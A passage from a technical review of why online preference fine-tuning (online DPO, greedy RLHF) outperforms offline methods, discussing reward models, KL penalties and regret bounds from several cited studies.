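
The hypothesis would explain why Tang and colleagues' online policies beat offline ones without extra labels. It also fits Singhal and colleagues' experiments, in which online DPO did especially well on a reward that only counted nouns. It is consistent with the opposite result in the NVIDIA simulation only if those answers were hard to judge or the reward models were badly trained.

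A large online gain on a task where judging is as hard as writing would be stronger evidence against the explanation that online methods do better because judging is easier than writing. So would a gap that persists with unlimited preference data, since enough data should eventually teach the policy directly. The constant gap in Swamy and colleagues' experiments doesn't settle this, because their full dataset may still have been too small.

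These experiments did not use PPO, RLOO or GRPO, despite the paper's subtitle, "The Value of Reinforcement Learning in Fine-Tuning". The benefit comes from learning a reward model first, so online DPO gets it when it uses a reward model but not when it learns directly from live labels. This matches Asghari and colleagues' simulation, in which updating the policy directly from new labels was less efficient than also using the labels to update a reward model.

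### Why online methods can work without deliberate exploration

Most online methods are greedy, meaning they optimise for the current estimate of the reward and sample from the resulting policy. They have no explicit incentive to look for rare good answers, unlike XPO, the method from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024).

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that greedy sampling can be enough. They measure regret, which is how far the current policy scores below the best policy on the KL-regularised objective, summed over all rounds. The standard guarantees without a KL penalty let regret grow with the square root of the number of rounds, whereas with the penalty, regret under greedy sampling grows at most logarithmically. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million multiplies the square root by about 32 but only doubles the logarithm.

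The KL penalty makes this possible because it keeps the policy random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy's probability for any answer stays within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference model's. Greedy sampling therefore always has some chance of trying each answer. In a simulation with six possible answers, its regret was only slightly higher than that of optimistic methods.

However, the guarantee also contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 but about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, a common value for DPO. When $\beta$ is 1, exploration is easy partly because the policy can change so little. Even the best policy could raise an answer's probability from 0.1% to at most 0.27%. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy can change much more, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful. The algorithm also refits its reward estimate to new labels every round, which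 standard RLHF does not do.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures regret only by whether the learned reward ranks the right answer first. By that measure, the total regret of both online DPO and greedy online RLHF stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. In Kang's simulation, again with six answers, both methods almost always identified the best answer well before round 100, and their curves were indistinguishable.

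The proof assumes that the best answer beats every alternative by a fixed margin. This assumption is unrealistic for chat, where two wordings of the same apology may be equally good. Kang chose a simulated problem that had such a margin. Kang also proves that offline RLHF's error on this measure falls exponentially with the amount of data, so the result can't explain why online training beats offline training.

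These results help explain why ordinary online DPO performs well without an exploration bonus, and why Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from choosing pairs actively. They would look doubtful if exploration methods regularly beat greedy ones with the same number of labels and the same $\beta$. Asghari and colleagues' large reduction in labels doesn't settle whether exploration helps, because their method both selected uncertain pairs and kept updating its reward model.
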